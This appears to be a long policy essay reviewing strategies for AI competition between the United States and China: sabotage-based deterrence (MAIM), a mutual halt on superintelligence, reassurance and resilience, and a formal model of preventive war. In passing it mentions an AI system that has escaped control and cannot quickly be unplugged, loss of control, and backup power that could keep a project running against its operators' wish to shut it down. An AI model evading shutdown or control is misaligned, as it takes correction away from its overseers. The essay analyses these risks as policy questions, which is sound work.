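Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a red line need not be exact, because a vague threat can deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would. In all of these cases, though, the forbidden act is easy to notice. Everyone can see a blackout, and radar can pick up an aircraft. But a company might look the same from outside whether its AI systems run 70% or 90% of its research. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore still need a red line that a rival can see being crossed.

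Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of computing power in data centres. States could monitor these activities far more easily and would have more time to respond. But they would also have to give up some other benefits of advanced AI for a while, and this version of deterrence comes close to enforcing a halt.

### Whether sabotage does more than delay

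MAIM was supposed to deter states from bidding for dominance by making them expect to fail. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can make failure certain enough. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware might reach only part of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of the machines it could have hit. In the crisis exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, but both keep advancing, only more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample.

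Disruption also seems harder than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that US authorities could not quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. Some of the obstacles are legal and would not bind a foreign attacker. Others would remain, such as the difficulty of finding where the system is running, and the backup power that kept data centres going in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection.

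The consequences for deterrence are serious because success would be so valuable. Suppose, for example, that a state would gain 100 times as much from success as it would lose from a sabotaged project. Racing is then worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above about 1%. To deter the state, sabotage would have to be almost certain to work, or the attacker would have to threaten much greater harm. Abecassis worries about the threat of greater harm because it would turn deterrence by denial, in which the rival expects to fail, into deterrence by punishment, in which it expects to suffer, and punishment is more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation. He acknowledges, however, that cautious leaders might refuse the gamble even when the average result favours it.

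Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr go further, arguing that a state may as well continue its AI programme if sabotage would destroy only the programme and giving in to the threat would mean losing it anyway. The state could also prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence. A state determined to keep racing would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. And if it rejected talks and inspections while it fortified its data centres, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile and could plan accordingly. Hendrycks and Khoja aim only to hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can build something more stable.

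This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, which is valuable if somebody uses it to make AI safer or to negotiate. It is also a retreat from the claim that nobody would bid. A better answer to the RAND objection is that a state that gives in might get something in return. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, and Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. A state loses much less if it and its rival both stop than if the rival destroys its programme and carries on. But each side would have to believe that the other had really stopped.

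### Hiding and dispersing the work

A state that expects sabotage can make its projects harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and training spread over many sites, and note that algorithm development depends less and less on any one place. At present, the evidence mostly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Other states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A developer that tried to remove all these weaknesses would spend time and money on doing so while its competitors spent theirs on better models.

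Mazarr and his colleagues nevertheless think that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The disagreement is partly about how many sites an attacker would need to hit. Stopping the most advanced project might require hitting only a few, at least until its owner moved the work, but holding back a whole country's AI for years would require hitting far more.

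Hendrycks and Khoja's answer may not last, because it relies on computing power being concentrated, which could change as technology does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that AI-assisted verification could help once development needs less computing power or fewer large sites, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks in the meantime, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. States could agree not to harden their data centres, but each would be tempted to harden its own in secret.

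### A threat that invites escalation

A state that threatens sabotage also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than nuclear war, and so hold back from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as proof that vague threats work. If they are right, the policy is also a reason to doubt that China would dare to sabotage an American project.

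Rehman and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes could change, but a state could more easily claim self-defence against a rival that has announced a bid for dominance than against one whose companies say they are building a product. The attacker would usually have to guess which kind of rival it was facing.

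Proponents' main reply to concerns about escalation is that the alternatives are worse. They fear that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Leaving projects open to limited sabotage gives such a country a less drastic option. Escalating in small steps also lets a state show that it is serious before it does anything irreversible. These are advantages over a secret race between fortified projects, provided that both sides understand the steps in the same way and the milder ones work. If an early cyberattack achieves nothing, the attacker must either escalate or show that its threat was empty.

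The United States could also refuse to accept sabotage of its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney describe how it could harden and hide them and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but they agree that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. If two governments could agree on inspections and on what neither may build, they would already have much of an arms control agreement, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

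## The case for stopping together

Supporters of MAIM expect states to fear a rival's superintelligence so much that they would sabotage it. Others think the same fear is a reason for neither side to try to build superintelligence. They argue that racing to build it is self-defeating, because a state that races for security ends up less secure even if it wins.

### Why winning might not be worth it

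In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument without claiming that superintelligence is near or uncontrollable. They take the assumptions of people who want to race, such as Aschenbrenner, and ask what else follows from them. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require its power to arrive in a sudden jump, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other is that states care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

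If both are true, an American project would give China the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on, and a limited attack on data centres could grow into a war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States might keep its work secret, but data centres and their energy use are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

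The same assumptions make loss of control more harmful and more likely. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. A project could pull so far ahead of its rivals only if its system's abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave the developers little time to work out how to control it.

If the United States avoids war and keeps control of its AI system, whoever directs that system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would be as dominant at home as abroad and could stage a coup much more easily. This danger is greatest when the system obeys perfectly. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that a project built quickly and in secret would protect liberal democracy, which is the usual reason for wanting the United States to win.

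A state has to avoid all three dangers. If, for illustration, it had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each one, it would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding them all.

### Whether the race is inevitable

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if its rival does and races only because it expects the rival to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did, so both would race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

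Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with scores. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why they think checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be enough.

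The scores are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If a state that raced alone got 9, it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The score of 0 for holding back alone also seems too mild, because the rival's decisive advantage would leave the state at its mercy. A score of −10 would raise the necessary confidence from 11% to about 58%. The assumption that makes racing so dangerous also makes misplaced trust more dangerous, so an agreement would need better checks than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

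### Three risks, and a rival that may not be racing

Rendall and colleagues gave a slightly different list in October 2026: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, and losing control. They include being overtaken because at most one state can win a race, and the winner might not be the state that started it. Two of the group, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

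They consider loss of control the gravest risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. These are opinions about systems that did not yet exist, so they are weak evidence of the true odds, but they are a good reason not to dismiss the danger. Competition also makes caution less effective, because if several developers each judge for themselves whether a system is safe to build, the least cautious one decides for everybody.

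Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when the threat looks large. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, US policy circles came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance.

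Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI supports this reading. But a secret programme might not appear in public evidence, and Chinese companies might pursue AGI even if it is not their government's goal. Even if China is not racing, it might refuse to stop because it wants better AI for its factories and hospitals. It may then object to limits on training large models, especially limits that keep it behind the United States.

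Miles Brundage's chapter in the Perry World House collection shows how competition could lead to disaster even if no state seeks dominance. He describes four kinds of crisis:

- Automated military systems could react to each other so fast that a war breaks out before people can intervene. He calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010.
- A state could attack to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability.
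- Terrorists or other groups could use AI for a biological attack or a cyberattack.
- People could lose control of an advanced system.

Competition makes all four more likely, because developers cut corners and the balance of power can change within weeks or months. Brundage's argument is stronger than Katzke and Futerman's because most of it does not depend on a decisive advantage. It also leads to a milder remedy that does not include a halt. He wants common standards for safety and security, audits to check compliance, and incentives such as access to advanced chips. States that broke the rules could face sanctions and, in extreme cases, military threats.

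### What a halt would involve

The best-known call for a ban on developing superintelligence is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Under the statement, the ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

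The institute also released a poll of Americans. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the poll's finding that only 5% support the current lack of regulation, but someone could want strict rules and still want to beat China.

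Signatories disagree about whether the Statement calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it only demands adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that a 2023 open letter proposed. The Statement sets no end date, and its conditions could take decades to meet. It also leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus, whether the Chinese public would have to agree as well as the American public, and how anyone would enforce the prohibition.

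In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown to a halt. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

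Rendall and colleagues are less sure that restrictions would work. They think steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible, and that joint safety research could succeed even if other initiatives fail. No state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

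Supporting a halt does not require goodwill towards China. Mark Beall, who signed the Statement, told a US House committee that Chinese military researchers "freely buy, steal, download, and then weaponize American technology", and wanted the United States to protect and promote its own technology. Beall (2025) also warned that superintelligence could be an existential crisis if any nation built it in today's conditions. A government could tighten chip controls and still offer to stop short of superintelligence, though China might not see the offer as sincere.

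### The objection that a halt helps China

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to the 2023 pause proposal in *Stop the AI Pause*. It argued that advocates of a unilateral halt had not considered how it might erode democracies' advantages over authoritarian competitors like China. Marc Thiessen (2026) makes a stronger version of the argument in *The AI danger that matters most?* He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who points out that the United States could always have caught up with the Soviet Union by building more missiles. But if better AI builds better AI, a country that falls behind may never catch up.

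These are good reasons not to stop alone, and supporters of a halt mostly agree. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, says that a prohibition must bind every actor in the world, including China. The group opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, calling it "unilateral disarmament". At AEI itself, Hal Brands argues in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if the United States considers a slowdown, it must seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return. Brose's point also applies to China. If nobody can recover from falling behind, China has at least as much to fear as the United States, which gives it a reason to accept a mutual halt but also a reason to attack if it can't get one.

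The remaining question is whether China would agree. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that people in the AI industry have often told him, after admitting that they are not experts on China, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, James Pethokoukis of AEI calls a US–China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040 an absurd premise. He may be right about current politics, but Rendall and colleagues' evidence suggests that China's refusal is still an assumption, which Washington could test by making an offer.

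Other critics reject even a mutual ban. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) says such proposals rest on speculation and recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. That approach is reasonable for dangers that appear gradually, but it would help much less if the first serious incident involved a system that nobody could stop.

### If the assumptions are wrong

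If Fearon is right that superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence, the main military reason to race disappears, and so does much of the reason to attack. This would support Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing is a mistake, but it would also make a treaty less urgent. The case for a halt would then depend mostly on the risk of losing control of a system, which could do enormous harm even if it could not defeat every army. Leaders might still act on a false belief that superintelligence would provide a decisive advantage. They might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues think likely, and see little reason to attack a rival or give anything up for a halt.

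Their argument also has less force against a government that wants only a general lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman say this was the dominant American view in 2024 and need not involve a race to superintelligence. Seeking a general lead is harder to separate from racing to superintelligence now that AI does much of the work of building its successors.

A state that trusts its own ability to control AI is harder to persuade. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will choose a 10% risk over a 20% one and go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision. But leaders who were 99% sure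 of keeping control would need that chance to be below 1%. Adding the risks of war and of a coup would make them more cautious, though confident leaders may discount those too. (Formal models of a moratorium examine how such beliefs affect the choice.)

An agreement to stop depends on how well each side can check the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would currently need huge data centres that satellites can see. They also suggest that rational states might need little checking, since each would know that the other had no reason to cheat. But a state would also need to know how confident its rival was of keeping control, and no inspector can measure that. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI acknowledges that dangerous AI work is hard to tell from benign work. He discusses sanctions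 and the destruction of infrastructure as possible penalties for violators. Enforcing a halt this way would resemble MAIM.

Checking compliance with a halt will probably get harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so even a successful halt might only delay it. If one side could cheat undetected, a mutual halt might in fact be unilateral, and AEI's objection would apply.

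## The case for reassurance and resilience

Some analysts think states can avoid a war over AI without racing, threatening sabotage or agreeing to stop. They mostly doubt that AI will let one country dominate the others. If they are right, a government can tolerate a rival's progress as long as it can protect itself and neither side panics. It should then reassure the rival and make its own society harder to damage, and it can start on much of this without a treaty.

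### Why nuclear retaliation would probably survive

Fearon makes the main argument for this doubt in his 2025 chapter for the Perry World House collection. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it far too dangerous to invade. It has not given them up, even though America has thousands more warheads. Enormous economic growth from AI would not change this. To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them.

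A first strike would have to destroy submarines at sea, missile launchers that move by road, bombers in the air and weapons hidden underground at nearly the same time. AI could make better use of sensor data, but the attack would still depend on thousands of machines and decisions working as planned, and it could not be tested realistically beforehand. Even very high reliability might not be enough. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would destroy them all only about 13% of the time.

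The target can also use decoys to make the search harder. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces. A state can protect its command systems from cyberattacks by isolating them more strictly from outside networks. A successful attack would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

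Missile defence looks no easier. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the claims of people who expect AI to bring dominance, including Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state need not use missiles at all. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across borders, and asks why they could not bring in small nuclear devices. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

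This argument is strong because the attacker fails if even one route stays open. But it depends on time, since a decoy helps only if it is ready before the attack. Fearon expects the need for factories, budgets and training to slow down any state that tries to turn an AI's ideas into weapons, which would give others time to respond, but an intelligence explosion might leave them much less. He acknowledges that some countermeasures are also dangerous. Missiles that need no contact after launch, for example, would be safe from hackers, but people couldn't intervene once the missiles were in the air.

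Fearon does not think AI would make great-power war impossible, because better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outlast a stronger opponent. But he expects AI to harm security most by giving small groups access to biological and chemical weapons, and through propaganda that destroys the trust governments need to act. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little to prevent either.

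### When leaders believe in the advantage anyway

Even if Fearon is right, a war could still start, because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on a policy exercise, partly supports this. Participants discussed what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. Some options might have helped American AI but made a crisis with China more dangerous. How seriously participants took these options depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be. They also wanted the government to be able to find this out quickly. The likelihood of an attack remains in dispute, and Burdette and Demelash, also of RAND, are among the sceptics.

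Forecasts about superintelligence may also be wrong. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence when we cannot yet conceive of it, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is a real risk. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

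This is a good reason not to be certain, but it adds little to the case for racing. As Fearon says, if we assume superintelligence could have any power we can imagine, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The more serious gap in his argument is that it covers only what states might do with AI. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own.

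Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, especially if its rival is already nervous. The state would give up very little by doing this, but he admits that it might not achieve much. AI companies get more attention than the US government on this subject, and strong claims help them attract investors.

### Mazarr's alternative to threats

Mazarr bases his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps over a fairly long period, with progress much faster in some fields than in others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are so complex that greater intelligence will not bring proportionate gains. In other fields, he expects that people will have to test discoveries and build factories before a country gains any advantage. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one side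 can impose its will and the other has to attack or submit.

He expects a series of separate dangers instead, such as a terrorist inventing a pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or an AI model causing harm on its own. Writing in early 2026, he thought the first might come within months. The later cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents fit this forecast well, though the acceleration Amodei described is harder to square with the expectation of a long, gradual path.

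Under Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would be open about its military posture and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. The two countries could also coordinate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. (The agreements they have actually reached are a better test of this than their statements.)

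The United States would therefore also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and its ability to trace attacks, and would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, it would become more resilient by protecting, dispersing and partly concealing its AI infrastructure. It would also prepare the rest of society with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed. An attacker could then not expect to cripple the country or escape retaliation.

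The promise of restraint would take an option away from the United States. If China came close to building a system that Washington thought nobody could control, Washington would have to break its promise or wait and hope. Beijing might also see continued US investment in AI as racing, whatever the motive.

A deeper problem is that the proposal's two halves, resilience and reassurance, conflict. Concealing and dispersing data centres protects them, but it also makes it harder for a rival to see what is happening or to stop it. Mueller notes that a state could reassure rivals by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack, as MAIM recommends, but that it "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". Mazarr can accept less vulnerability because he expects no sudden leap that a rival would urgently need to stop. If he is wrong, hardening the data centres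 might frighten the rival more than the promises reassured it.

### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to the whole period before AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards. They are not trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

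Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection explains how such protection deters. A state can intercept attacks, hide likely targets, strengthen them, or keep spare capacity at home and in allied countries. How it strengthens a target depends on what the target is, since an attacker might fire a missile at a data centre, hack its software, or bribe or kill its staff. If enough of these attacks look likely to fail, the rival has little reason to try them.

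Much of this does not depend on trust, because the defences are already there and a rival does not have to believe a threat or a promise. Most of them also add little to a state's ability to attack, so they should cause less alarm than new weapons. This is less clear for the part of Rideout that counters a rival's armed forces. For example, a cyber tool that could disable Chinese drones might look to Beijing like preparation for a first strike, which would bring back the security dilemma.

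The main drawback is that a state has to pay for protection in advance, whether or not an attack comes. Spare capacity and strict security make companies less efficient and may slow their AI research, which governments will mind most if they think being first is very valuable. American AI companies are private and may refuse to take these measures. Partial protection may also help little, because an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. When an attack costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks do, even a small chance of success may tempt a rival.

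Money spent on resilience might not be wasted even if no attack comes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats AI accidents as a normal part of using the technology and argues that countries that cope with them better will gain an economic edge. In its scenarios, even modest differences in resilience could become a decisive advantage over time. This economic argument makes resilience easier to justify to a government that mostly wants to stay ahead.

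Rideout offers less to people who expect to lose control of AI, because it does not slow development. It could even make matters worse, since the spare data centres and backup power that keep a project running through a Chinese attack might also keep it running when its own operators want to shut it down.

### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States, if it might gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, could convince China that it would not use that advantage to threaten China's survival as a state. They call such use "trampling". They doubt that AI will bring such an advantage, but they think the United States would benefit from offering reassurance, because China might attack first if it feared that the United States would gain one.

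A state could use two methods to reassure rivals that it won't trample on them. A costly signal is an action whose cost shows what the state intends or changes its incentives. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A foreclosure guarantee makes trampling very difficult or impossible. One example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an enemy's attack.

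In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting its rival. If it loses 20 when it breaks its word, it still comes out 80 ahead. Spending 20 in advance on a gesture of goodwill doesn't make its promise believable either, because the money is gone whatever it does later and it can still gain the full 100. It would gladly make the gesture if this kept the rival from attacking early. When the penalty is large enough, the rival does not need to know whether the government is aggressive, because either kind would keep its word.

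A penalty that large is very hard to arrange, because a promise made now may not bind a far stronger state later. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. Chips that are very valuable today might matter little to an economy transformed by powerful AI. The United States might also take them back by force, though it would have to overpower the host before the host could destroy them.

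Intentions can change as well. A president who sincerely promised restraint would eventually leave office, and the successor might want something else. Even the same leader might become more aggressive once domination was within reach. Regular diplomacy can show that American aims have not changed, but it cannot show what they would be after such a large shift in power.

Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems if they worked, because other states would not need to trust a state that could not attack. But active shields would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and China would need to check that the United States was not also building ordinary weapons. The shields would also have to detect attacks reliably, even if their owner faked one or an enemy disguised one. A narrower limit, such as missiles that disable themselves over Chinese territory, may be more practical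 because each missile would only have to detect its own location.

The United States could also try to build AI systems that always refuse to help with trampling. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and each system would have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped to build. Patell and Guest warn that locking in an AI's goals in this way would probably make the AI harder to correct later. A guarantee that reassured China could therefore increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

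The stronger measures would require the United States to give up part of its sovereignty. Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely to accept this at present, and they are far from sure that it should. Less demanding measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Even these need careful design. For example, a 2014 bill on war powers would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might meet neither condition. New rules for secret AI weapons might also reveal to China that such weapons were on the way.

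Weak measures could still be useful, because China would not be certain of the worst. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, or that the United States would use it to trample China. Suppose China rates the harm from a preventive war at 30 and the harm from being trampled at 100. Attacking makes sense only if China puts the chance of being trampled above 30%. If it gave each of the three conditions a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the combined chance would be about 34%, and it would attack. If American restraint lowered only the last of these, to 50%, the combined chance would fall to about 25%, and China would wait.

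These numbers are invented, but they show why reassurance does not have to be complete. It can also be temporary if China expects to catch up. This is a better reason to take Patell and Guest's proposal seriously than any of their more exotic devices.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Reassurance may work by changing a rival's expectations, but careless talk can change them for the worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh traces the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence mostly to American sources and calls it a "dangerous fiction". He fears that it could become self-fulfilling, according to a Transformer article by one of his co-authors. If China responded to American talk by racing, that would seem to prove the Americans right.

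In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader consolidate its position indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that China is already racing for that advantage. The public evidence mostly supports him. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop it. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but Chinese firms have invested far less in it than American ones.

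There is less evidence that American talk has changed what China does. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the new US AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is what Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would predict, but it is only one anecdote, and it concerns the debate in China rather than any decision to race.

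Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and argue that the contest isn't worth running. American politicians would lose a useful argument by accepting this. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies have used the argument to win military contracts and oppose regulation, and without it the government might find it harder to pay for research or the defences that Rideout needs. A government that stopped talking about a race might also be slower to notice if a real one began, so it would need the close watch on foreign AI programmes that Mazarr recommends.

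## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

Each of the four positions depends on a guess about whether a state would attack a rival's AI project. MAIM relies on rivals carrying out their threats, while keeping the United States ahead relies on China letting it pull away. No government has openly attacked another country's AI research to stop it from getting ahead, so the evidence comes from theory, past attacks on nuclear programmes, and exercises. Most of it suggests that open war over AI is unlikely as long as both sides have nuclear weapons, though covert sabotage is much more plausible.

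### When attacking looks better than waiting

Fearon explained why a declining state might attack a rising one. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) examined how big the shift in power has to be for this to happen. A state that is strong now can use its strength to secure a good outcome. To keep the peace, its weaker rival must promise it an outcome at least as good. But if the rival is about to become much stronger, the rival will want to break that promise, so the strong state acts "while it still has the chance".

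This example of the calculation uses invented numbers and is simpler than Powell's own model. Two states are dividing something that is worth 1 today and *n* over the whole future. A war would settle the division for good. The rising state would win a war today with chance *r* and a later war with the higher chance *q*. Whoever wins, the declining state would lose *c*₁ from the fighting and the rising state would lose *c*₂.

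If the declining state attacks today, it can expect (1 − *r*)(1 + *n*) − *c*₁. If it waits, the most its rival can offer it today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Later, the rising state could expect *nq* − *c*₂ from a war and will accept no less than that in a deal, which leaves the declining state with at most *n*(1 − *q*) + *c*₂. Comparing the two, the declining state does better by attacking if:

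*n*(*q* − *r*) − *r* > *c*₁ + *c*₂

The left side measures the pressure to attack. The declining state loses *n*(*q* − *r*) as its rival grows stronger, and the most the rival can give up today to compensate it is *r*. Suppose *n* is 5 and the rising state would have a 50% chance of winning a war now (*r*) and a 95% chance later (*q*). The pressure is 5 × 0.45 − 0.5, or 1.75. The declining state attacks if war costs the two sides a total of 1, but not if it costs 6, the value of everything they are dividing.

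| What the declining state expects | Pressure to attack | Attack if war costs 1? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's project will succeed | 1.75 | Yes |
| The project has an even chance of success | 0.625 | No |
| The same, plus an expected loss of 0.5 from the rival losing control | 1.125 | Yes |
| The project will succeed, but an attack has only an even chance of stopping it | 0.625 | No |
| The project will succeed, but the rival's lead will last for only two-fifths of the future | 0.4 | No |
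| The rival's chance of winning will rise only from 50% to 60% | 0 | No |

An expected loss of 0.5 could be, for instance, a one-in-ten chance of a disaster in which the declining state loses 5. In the example, a fairly small fear of this kind is enough to make the state attack after all, because it expects more harm from letting the project continue.

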